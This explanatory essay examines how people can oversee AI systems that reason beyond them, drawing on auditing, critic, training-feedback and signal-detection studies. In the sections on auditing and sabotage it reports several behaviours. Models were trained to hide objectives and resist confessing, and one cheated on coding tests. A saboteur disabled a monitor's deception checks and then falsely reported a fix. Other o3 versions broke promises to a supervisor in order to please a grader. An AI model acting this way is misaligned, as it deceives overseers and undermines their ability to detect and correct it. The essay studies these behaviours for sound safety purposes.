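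According to Toyota UK's *Andon*, any worker may pull the cord on seeing a threat to the quality of a vehicle. The worker doesn't have to know the cause. A signboard shows which station the signal came from, so the supervisor can start with that station's work instead of the whole car. The fault may still have begun earlier, as when a door won't close because another station fitted the hinge badly. But because people designed the line, somebody can trace the fault back.

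The European Union's AI Act divides the work in a similar way for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to notice anomalies and stop the system. Under Article 20, the provider, the organisation that puts the system on the market, must take corrective action when needed.

These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them a few days beforehand. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to Leaseurope, which represents European leasing companies.

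A provider can often do more than an overseer because it has the training data, earlier versions of the system and reports from other users. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update before it had worked out the cause. But if a system reasons better than any human, the provider's engineers may be no better than the overseer at finding the bad step in its argument. The overseer may then have nobody to call, unlike Toyota's worker, who can call a supervisor who understands the job.

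### Searching a model for a hidden objective

To test whether investigators can diagnose an AI model, researchers have deliberately given a model a fault, so that the right answer is known. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a kind of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways the developers didn't intend. Four teams of people who didn't know the objective then looked for it, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

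In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI investigator given the same challenge. It could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools to examine its internal activity. The investigator found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often got stuck on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

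The interpretability tools and the training data search were key to these successes, and an overseer who sees only a model's answers has neither. The figures may slightly overstate the investigator's ability, because Anthropic had used the same challenge while developing it.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

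The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% of the time with the best extra tool. This tool used a second model to write many different texts for the suspect model to continue outside the usual chat format, where the suspect model was more likely to reveal what it had learned.

The benefit of the tools depended heavily on how the suspect had acquired its behaviour. They helped most with models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. The investigator's average success rate on these models was 22%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

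The investigator often had the evidence it needed and still reached the wrong conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues write that "surfacing evidence for a behavior is easier than conclusively identifying it." One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. An interpretability tool showed internal activity related to programming competitions, but the investigator asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. Another model became peppier as a conversation went on. The investigator read summaries that described this change but wrongly diagnosed sycophancy.

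Some tools made the investigator less successful. When the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often reported faults they didn't have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22%.

Stronger investigators would probably do better than Haiku 4.5. But even a successful audit shows only what a model tends to do wrong. Developers still have to work out what to change in its training, then check that the change removed the behaviour and not just the signs of it.

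### A person and an AI auditor together

The best results so far come from people working with AI auditors. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) audited five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An AI auditor tested each model in about 2,100 simulated situations, scored the transcripts and wrote a report. A human researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

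The AI auditor's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. In its notes on individual transcripts, the auditor had almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but the overall report didn't include this evidence. All five models misbehaved in minor ways fairly often, which obscured the serious cases. The researcher found the serious cases by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

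The AI narrowed thousands of transcripts down to a few suspicious ones, and the person worked out what they meant. This worked because he could recognise sabotage when he saw it. Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, and some saboteurs stated their intentions outright. But an overseer reading an argument beyond her understanding might read the faulty step without recognising the fault.

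### AI critics and false criticisms

An AI critic reads a piece of work and points out specific flaws, so the overseer can check each one instead of searching for them, but some of the flaws it reports aren't real.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find errors in code. Paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than experienced contractors who reviewed the same code, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. It also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints than they did.

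Other contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could edit or delete them. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and invented fewer. McAleese and colleagues also found that when a critic made more claims, it caught more bugs, but more of its claims were false. A developer therefore has to choose how readily a critic should object.

More recent critics can find flaws in research papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some criticisms came from the papers' original human reviewers and the rest from three AI models. The scientists spent 469 hours deciding whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

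| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI critics made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but when they were right, their points were more often important. About a quarter of their criticisms were ones no human reviewer had raised, and 82% of those were correct. An overseer with an AI critic would therefore hear about real flaws that she and her colleagues would have missed.

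She would also hear about flaws that don't exist. If a critic makes five criticisms and each has an independent 84% chance of being correct, the chance that all five are correct is 42%. Checking the criticisms isn't always easy either. When two scientists judged the same criticism, they disagreed about whether it was correct 14% of the time.

In Manzey's experiments with alarms, people coped well with frequent false alarms when they could check each one quickly. The same probably applies to false criticisms. If the overseer can check the step that the critic objects to, a false criticism wastes a little of her time. If she can't, she has to decide which of two AI systems to believe, and her sense that something is wrong may be the only other evidence she has.

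### When only a similar system can diagnose the fault

Once an argument is too difficult for any human, the only available investigator may be an AI much like the one that wrote it, and the two may share blind spots. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers. Both criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper in 21% of pairs when both reviewers were AI models, compared with 3% when both were human.

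These percentages exaggerate the difference, because the AI reviewers made about four criticisms each and the human reviewers about nine. Two identical lists of four would match in a quarter of their pairs, but two identical lists of nine would match in only a ninth. Even allowing for this, the AI reviewers agreed far more than the humans did, although the AI reviewers came from three companies. Asking several of them may add little to asking one, as with readers who all had the same training.

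An investigator may also be untrustworthy in the same way as the system it investigates. Treutlein and colleagues describe a simulation in which a model that has learned to sabotage must repair a program that monitors AI models' outputs and keeps running out of memory. The model empties the program's lists of warning signs for deception and self-preservation, then reports that it has fixed the problem. The program would no longer crash, but it would also no longer detect either behavior. A model that hadn't learned to sabotage also gave a clearly false report when acting as a monitor.

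Developers can test an investigator on faults whose causes they already know, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. This shows whether it can diagnose them, but the investigator may be less reliable or less honest when the faulty system is a copy of itself.

A safer approach is to accept only diagnoses that someone can check without trusting the investigator. In one of Anthropic's examples, the investigator used an interpretability tool to form the hypothesis that a model recommended bottled water too often, then tested it by talking to the model. Any human could have run that test, though few would have thought of the hypothesis. For a mathematical argument, an AI could offer a counterexample to one line. But many flaws in long arguments cannot be demonstrated so simply, and the overseer would have to take the investigator's word for those.

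### How training can find what to change

Training can correct a system even if neither a person nor an AI states what was wrong. It relies on credit assignment, or working out which choices contributed to a success or failure. A learning algorithm can do this statistically, using only a right-or-wrong verdict on each of many attempts.

Suppose a model tries the same problem many times and uses method A in half of its attempts and method B in the other half. Method A gives the right answer 60% of the time and method B 40%. The algorithm doesn't know this. It gives each right answer a score of 1 and each wrong answer a score of 0, then subtracts the average score, which is 0.5. A right answer therefore counts as +0.5 and a wrong one as −0.5. On average, the two methods receive:

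- Method A: 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1
- Method B: 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.1

The algorithm makes whatever the model did in a high-scoring attempt more likely and whatever it did in a low-scoring one less likely, so the model gradually uses method A more. A single attempt gives almost no evidence of which method is better, since either could produce a right answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that a reward for the final answer doesn't show which step caused success or failure. The difference between the methods becomes clear only over many attempts, much as Tarantula identifies suspicious lines of code by comparing many passing and failing tests.

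An overseer who can only flag answers as wrong could supply these verdicts. If she is right 72% of the time and her mistakes are random, method A will seem to succeed 54% of the time and method B 46%. Training would still favour method A, but it would need about five times as many attempts to do so as reliably as with error-free verdicts. Consistent mistakes are more serious, because if she always approves a certain kind of wrong answer, training will teach the model to produce more of them, and extra attempts will reinforce the error.

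Long tasks make credit assignment much harder, because later steps blur the effect of earlier ones. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, calculates how quickly this happens in a simplified model that covers both factories and AI reasoning. If each later step preserves 85% of the remaining evidence about an earlier one, judging a step ten places further from the end takes about five times as many results. In one example, a factory makes computer chips in 50 stages and tests 10,000 finished wafers, which is enough to judge only about the last 47 stages. If each stage preserved 90% of the evidence instead, the same tests would be enough to judge all 50.

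Extra attempts from the same starting point help less than independent ones would, because their results tend to be similar. If the correlation between results is 0.1, any number of attempts provides at most as much evidence as ten independent ones. Emadi finds that checks along the way help much more, since each one provides new evidence about the steps just before it. These checks require someone who is able to carry them out.

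### Judging the answer or judging each step

An overseer who can only sense that something is wrong can judge the final answer, which is enough for training on outcomes but not for training on the process. Process training needs a judgment of each step, so someone must already have located the errors.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on school mathematics problems. For one form of process feedback, people read the model's solutions and marked the first major mistake. Process and outcome feedback produced similar error rates on final answers. For example, among models that used a learned scoring system to choose between their solutions, the rate was 16.6% with outcome feedback and 14.8% with process feedback.

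The methods differed in the reasoning behind their right answers. A reward for the final answer can't discourage a mistake that doesn't change that answer. When Uesato and colleagues rewarded a model directly for its final answers and gave it only five worked solutions as examples, at least 12.4% of its right answers contained a wrong step, compared with 3.8% for their best process-based method.

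These rates are rough because the people judging the steps often disagreed. The 12.4% rate would fall to 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both judges saw it, and rise to 22.8% if one judge were enough.

Outcome feedback worked better when it was used to train a separate model to score solutions, and those scores were then used to train the model solving the problems. Among solutions with right answers, the share containing a wrong step fell to 5.5%. The scoring model was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its scores for individual steps matched people's judgements of those steps more closely than they matched the final results. It had apparently learned something about where errors were without anyone marking them.

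In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues collected human judgements of solution steps on a much larger scale. They used these to train a verifier, a model that predicts whether each step is correct. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over outcome feedback at about 8%, and notes that the labelling took significant human work.

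Later researchers replaced the human judgements with calculations. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes one such method, Math-Shepherd, which has a model continue from a given step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If the success rate drops sharply after a step, that step is probably a mistake. This method locates errors by checking only final answers, but it takes a lot of computing. It can also miss a bad step, because a model sometimes recovers from a mistake and reaches the right answer.

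### Reinforcement learning since 2025

Work since 2025 on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, has shown how much models can learn from a simple verdict. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason from automatic checks of its final answers and their format. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions and did not mark its steps. It became strong at reasoning, although its writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

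DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps and given up, for reasons that *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. If a second model does the judging, the first model learns to exploit its mistakes. A simple check of the final answer gives less information, but it is harder to exploit if the check is reliable.

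A model can even learn to locate errors from feedback only on whether it judged a whole solution correctly. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a small model reason about solutions to mathematics problems, label each step as right or wrong, and then give an overall verdict. They rewarded it only when the overall verdict was correct, regardless of its step labels.

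The labels improved anyway. After training on 3,200 solutions, the model's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 on a test of finding the first wrong step or recognising that there was none. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had no special training for the task, scored about 79. Checking the steps had helped the small model reach correct verdicts, so rewarding those verdicts also improved its checking.

Fan and colleagues show mathematically when this should work. The information that the model's written reasoning contains about which steps are right is at least

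(uncertainty at first glance) − (uncertainty from wrong verdicts) − (uncertainty left once the steps are known)

Each term is in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. The first is how hard it is to tell whether a solution is right before reasoning about it. The second depends on how often the model's final verdicts are wrong, and the third on how fully the correctness of the steps determines whether the answer is correct. Suppose the verdict starts out as a coin toss, the trained model is wrong 10% of the time, and the steps fully determine the answer. The reasoning must then contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits of information about the steps.

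If the model can already detect at first glance that a solution looks wrong, the first term is small. At 0.4 bits, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. The model can earn its rewards from that first impression, so training gives it little incentive to learn where the error is. A radiologist who recognises an abnormal breast by its overall texture may be in a similar position.

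The gains were also smaller outside mathematics. On tasks in which AI agents used tools over several steps, the same small model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent can take a bad step and still succeed, so the final result is weaker evidence about each step. All of this training also used verdicts known to be correct, whereas an overseer's suspicions may be wrong.

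### Learning what the grader rewards

The verdicts in training come from a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person. Developers hope the model will learn to do the task well, but it could instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

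To tell them apart, the Apollo Research and OpenAI researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They used early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents, such as articles and memos, indicating that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained another copy of each on documents indicating the reverse.

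Each copy then faced a situation in which it could finish a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader rewarded. In coding tests on harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the model also sided with the grader more as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between tests.

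Højmark and colleagues studied one training run, which lacked the safety training a released model would receive, and they planted the models' beliefs. The results therefore don't show how often released models behave like this, but they do show that ordinary training on verdicts can make a model more responsive to its grader. If the grader is flawed, such a model "pursues what *looks* correct over what *is* correct".

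A model that learns from an overseer's flags may learn to avoid the flags instead of the errors. Her flags would then become rarer whether or not its reasoning had improved, and she would need other evidence to tell whether it had.

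## How much can an overseer correct by intuition alone?

An overseer who can only sense that something is wrong can stop an AI, ask it to try again or choose between its answers. This can remove more than half of the AI's errors if they vary from one attempt to the next, but retrying may remove none if the same errors recur. To say what to change, the overseer needs knowledge that this sense doesn't provide, and she may sense errors less reliably when the AI reasons better than she does.

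### Five responses and what each requires

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists what an overseer can do when she finds a risk: correct an output, halt a process, flag a case, escalate a decision, or have the system retrained or redesigned. Some of these actions require her to know much more than others. The scale below runs from the least demanding to the most.

| Response | What she has to know | Example |
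|---|---|---|
| Stop | Something is probably wrong, and stopping is safe | She doesn't use the AI's conclusion |
| Reject and retry | The same, and that a new attempt may avoid the error | She asks for a fresh proof |
| Choose among alternatives | Which answer seems soundest | She picks one of three bridge designs |
| Direct attention to a region | Roughly where the problem is | She asks for more detail on the middle of the argument |
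| Specify the correction | What is wrong and what should change | She points out that line 5 divides by zero |

An overseer can stop, retry or choose between answers by judging each answer as a whole, which intuition can supply. The same is true of rolling back, since that is also a choice between alternatives. To direct attention or specify a correction, she has to know something about the answer's parts.

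### How many of her alarms are false?

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets five wrong. The overseer has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.16 and a neutral threshold, meaning that she is as likely to miss a wrong answer as to flag a right one. She then flags 72% of the wrong answers and 28% of the right ones:

- Wrong answers flagged: 0.72 × 5 = 3.6
- Right answers flagged: 0.28 × 95 = 26.6
- Wrong answers accepted: 0.28 × 5 = 1.4
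- Right answers accepted: 0.72 × 95 = 68.4

She flags about 30 answers, and fewer than four of them are wrong. The error rate among the 70 she accepts is 2%, down from 5% overall. She has removed most of the errors by intuition alone, but she has also rejected more than a quarter of the correct answers.

The d′ of 1.16 is an illustrative figure taken from the radiologists who glimpsed mammograms, and an overseer reading an AI's reasoning could do better or worse. But one group of people checking an AI's work had a similar sensitivity. For *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had secretly replaced some of the ratings with wrong ones. The reviewers disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the sound ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They used a higher threshold than the overseer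 in the example, so they raised fewer false alarms and missed more errors. The researchers had left out planted errors that took outside knowledge to recognise, so the reviewers might have caught fewer errors in ordinary use.

The table shows how the results change with the error rate and the threshold.

| Situation | Answers flagged, out of 100 | Wrong answers among them | Error rate among accepted answers |
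|---|---|---|---|
| 5% wrong, neutral threshold | 30 | 3.6 | 2.0% |
| 1% wrong, neutral threshold | 28 | 0.7 | 0.4% |
| 5% wrong, with the reviewers' 44% hits and 10% false alarms | 12 | 2.2 | 3.2% |
| 5% wrong, higher threshold (31% hits, 5% false alarms) | 6 | 1.6 | 3.7% |

Making errors rarer barely reduces the number of flags, because most flags are false alarms. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines an AI that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, 99 of them correct. The overseer would flag about 28 papers a day, including the incorrect one on about seven days in ten. According to the essay, an AI that wrote only ten papers a year, each with a formally verified proof, would be preferable.

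*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold. In simplified form, the overseer should flag an answer only if her impression is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one, where

β = (right answers / wrong answers) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error)

If five answers in 100 are wrong and a missed error is as bad as a false alarm, the best β is 95/5, or 19. An overseer with a d′ of 1.16 would very rarely have an impression that strong, so she should flag only about one answer in 500. The neutral threshold, which flags 30 in 100, is best if a missed error is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one answer in 100 is wrong, a missed error has to be 99 times as bad for that threshold to be best. A ratio of 99 may be reasonable for a bridge design, but not for a list of films to watch.

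### What happens after she rejects an answer

If the overseer discards the answers she flags, 30 questions out of 100 are left without an answer. She can instead ask the AI to try again until she accepts an answer, or ask for two answers to every question and choose between them. With a d′ of 1.16, she would choose correctly 79% of the time when one answer is right and the other is wrong.

| Response | Right answers used | Wrong answers used | Questions without an answer |
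|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Discard whatever she flags | 68 | 1.4 | 30 |
| Retry until she accepts, if errors vary | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose between two answers, if errors vary | 97.8 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Retry or choose, if errors recur | 95 | 5 | 0 |

If errors vary from one attempt to the next, retrying works well and takes an average of only 1.4 attempts per question. But suppose the AI always gets the same five questions wrong. Each new attempt gives the overseer another chance to miss the error, so if she keeps asking, she eventually accepts a wrong answer to all five. Choosing between two answers doesn't help either, because both are wrong. But if the same flaw bothers her every time, she may never accept an answer, which is at least a sign that she needs another kind of help.

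Real AI errors are a mixture of occasional and consistent failures. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists corrected or removed faulty questions in six physics tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol then attempted each remaining question four times. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, it answered correctly on 79% of its attempts. If its errors had been independent, it would have failed all four attempts on about 0.2% of the questions. It actually failed all four on 9%, and these questions account for about 40% of its wrong answers. On the other five tests, the questions it failed all four times accounted for 16% to 77% of its wrong answers, though some of those tests had only about 50 questions.

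*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both kinds of error. It tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, once with web access and once without. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same wrong conclusion about an infinite series both times. On another problem, it started from the wrong data only when it had web access. A retry could have fixed the mistake about the data, but probably not the one about the series.

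Asking a different AI does not always help an overseer who suspects an error. *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level mathematical proofs, reports that different models sometimes independently take the same faulty shortcut. Their agreement could reassure the overseer even though the suspicion was correct.

### Pointing to a region, or naming the error

An overseer can direct attention to part of an argument without knowing that it is wrong. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results that an internal model had produced. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines its own project's reviews of the proofs. One reviewer found no error in the eighth chapter but thought several steps were too compressed to check, and asked for a major revision. The audit classes this as "verification incomplete", which means the reviewer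 neither confirmed the proof nor found a fault in it.

The reviewer only had to know which steps they couldn't follow. That is a useful guide for a specialist who can follow nearly everything else, but an overseer who can't follow most of a superhuman argument would have to point to most of it, which would hardly narrow the search.

Naming a specific error is more useful than noticing that something is wrong, but it is also easier to get wrong. In an early audit of another chapter, the auditors reported that one condition in a proof was reversed. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, but the original formula was correct, so the auditors withdrew the objection.

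An overseer who can say what is wrong with an AI's answer may not need to know the right one. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge reported errors in another AI's proofs, and experts confirmed 26 of the reports and rejected three. The second AI then retried the 26 proofs with confirmed errors. It was given a summary of the error to avoid but no human proof, and all 26 new versions were correct. It might have fixed some of them without the summaries, so the result doesn't show how much the summaries helped.

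Replacing a suspect answer with her own is much riskier. Of the 30 answers the overseer flags in the main example, about 27 are right. She would have to answer 88% of those questions correctly just to match the AI working alone. If she got half of them right, the total number of right answers would fall from 95 to about 83.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. When the AI was right 90% of the time, the participants were right only 81% of the time, so they would have been more accurate if they had accepted every recommendation.

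### Does her intuition still work on better reasoning?

The figures so far hold only if the overseer's suspicions are equally reliable whatever she reads. She learned what errors look like from work she could understand, so a correct argument that uses an unfamiliar method may seem as wrong to her as a faulty one. If this lowered her d′ to 0.5, with a neutral threshold, she would flag 41 answers out of 100, only three of which would be wrong. Of the answers she accepted, 3.4% would be wrong. At a d′ of 0, that would rise to 5%, the same as if she had accepted everything.

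TheoPhysEval shows how experts can wrongly reject the work of a very capable AI. Each of its 50 problems would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of them when it had web access. Chandra and colleagues at first thought it had got several more wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. The corrected solutions showed that Astra had been right in every one of these cases.

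A mismatch between two answers, not a hunch, raised the alarm in these cases. The mismatch didn't show which answer was wrong, but the experts could find out by reworking the calculations. An overseer who only felt that Astra's answer was wrong would have had no way to discover her mistake.

Ansari and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. For three of the tests, they examined 152 questions on which graders had rejected all of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers. The model had made a real error on only four of them. In the other 148, the question or reference answer was faulty, or the grader had failed to recognise a right answer. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Many of these mistakes were mechanical, so they are weak evidence about human judgement. The audit also covered only rejected answers, so it doesn't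 show how many wrong answers the graders had accepted.

Better AI makes this problem worse, even if the people checking it are as good as before. Suppose an expert's reference answers are wrong 5% of the time. If an AI is wrong 40% of the time, most of their disagreements come from the AI's errors. If it is wrong 2% of the time, about five in seven come from the expert's errors.

Other evidence suggests that good AI work is also harder to judge. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional tasks, expert graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. They agreed most about the less capable models, whose work was easier to distinguish from a human's. This may be partly because two good pieces of work are harder to rank than a good one and a bad one. *IMProofBench* reports that a model's proof often contains just one false claim or unjustified assumption, which the model states confidently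 and may call a "well-known result". An overseer who relies on a general impression of quality could easily miss it.

An overseer's knowledge of the subject also matters. One video in Dong and colleagues' study placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI caught the mistake, but all 12 reviewers initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge.

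An overseer may also distrust herself instead of the AI. Schlicker and colleagues gradually reduced their AI's reliability from 90% to zero. Half the participants classified each heart sound before they saw the AI's advice. These first classifications stayed about as accurate throughout, but the participants' confidence in them fell faster than their trust in the AI. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Participants could do the task themselves, so it should have been easier than overseeing superhuman reasoning. But many were still in training, and the researchers had told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate.

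Long explanations could affect an overseer in two ways, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes for AI models that oversee other AI models. A convincing explanation might make errors harder to recognise, which would lower d′, the measure of how well the overseer tells good work from bad. Or each extra step might give the overseer something else to doubt, leading to more rejections of correct work without lowering d′. Adjusting the overseer's threshold would help in the second case, but in the first it would only exchange one kind of mistake for another.

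None of these studies measures hunches about reasoning that the judge can't follow. Researchers could test an overseer on difficult problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in TheoPhysEval, and count how often her suspicions were right. This would also give her the feedback that reliable intuition requires. However, her skill might not carry over to questions that nobody can check, where intuitive oversight would matter most.

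### Does correction require understanding?

Some philosophical accounts of explanation imply that an alarm can't guide a correction. James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation has to show what would have happened if things had been different. A cracked hose explains an engine's overheating because the engine would have stayed cool with an intact hose. Alison Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities in "Understanding Why" (2016). Someone who understands why a proof fails can explain the failure in her own words and work out what would happen in a similar case.

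The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Counterfactual Thinking* gives the example of a footballer who thinks, "if I had aimed more to the left, I would have scored". This thought can improve his next shot. If he knew only that he had missed, he wouldn't know whether to aim further left or right. Similarly, an overseer who has only an alarm knows that something is wrong but not how to correct it.

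Alvin Goldman argued in "Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge" (1976) that people can know something by being able to tell it apart from the relevant alternatives, even if they can't explain how they do it. On this view, an overseer who can reliably tell sound answers from faulty ones knows enough to decide which to accept. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that reliable error detection is crucial to oversight. They propose studying it as signal detection, which separates how well people recognise errors from how readily they report them.

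An overseer who can only tell good answers from bad ones can still stop an AI, reject an answer or choose between two answers, without knowing what caused the error. But she does have to know what her own action, such as stopping or retrying, will do. In Woodward's terms, she has to know what would change if she took that action, even if she doesn't know what would have to change to prevent the fault. The operators at Three Mile Island turned down the emergency pumps because they were wrong about what would happen if they did.

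To specify a correction, the overseer also has to answer that question about the fault itself. One possible way round this is that an AI could propose several corrections and let her choose the one that seems soundest. Choosing a correction is easier than specifying one, which is the hardest response on the scale, but this works only if the list includes a good correction and she can recognise it.

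She could also have the AI change one step at a time until the argument no longer seems wrong. She would then understand what causes her unease, but not necessarily the error, because clearer wording might remove the unease and leave the error in place.

### What counts as effective oversight?

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer an account that can accommodate both views. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if she meets four conditions:

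- **Causal power:** she can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the risk and about an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** she can decide what to do and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk.

How much an overseer has to know depends on the situation. Someone who sees that a factory robot is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex can count as an effective overseer, even if she has no idea why the robot malfunctioned. An overseer of an AI that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation and report the problem to the provider. Intuition can therefore be enough when stopping the system or rejecting its output reduces the risk, but not when the risk can be reduced only by changing a particular part of the system.

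Later work mostly builds on this account. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts the four conditions and adds advice on making the overseer's job meaningful and motivating. Gaube and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, distinguish three increasingly demanding goals. In a handover, the human takes over when the AI fails. In error detection, she identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, she and the AI do better together than either would alone.

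An overseer can't take over a task that requires superhuman reasoning, so handover may be the hardest of the three for her, although Gaube and colleagues rank it as the least demanding. She could still achieve synergy without being able to answer the questions herself. In the main example, retrying raises the number of right answers from 95 to 98 if errors vary between attempts, but adds nothing if the same errors recur.

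Other authors doubt that human oversight should be assumed to work. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a human to a decision doesn't alone produce better outcomes. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* points out that there is no general measure of how reliable overseers are, so their presence can create a false sense of security. Even measured accuracy can mislead, because people who perform equally well overall may use different thresholds and so make different mistakes, as *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) notes. An organisation would therefore have to measure an overseer's hits and false alarms separately before relying on her intuition.

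It would also have to let her act on that intuition. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must write a report justifying every override may accept an output they distrust if they can't give a good reason for rejecting it. An overseer who relies on intuition will often be in this position. Requiring reasons could prevent some false alarms, but it could also make her suppress warnings that only she can give.
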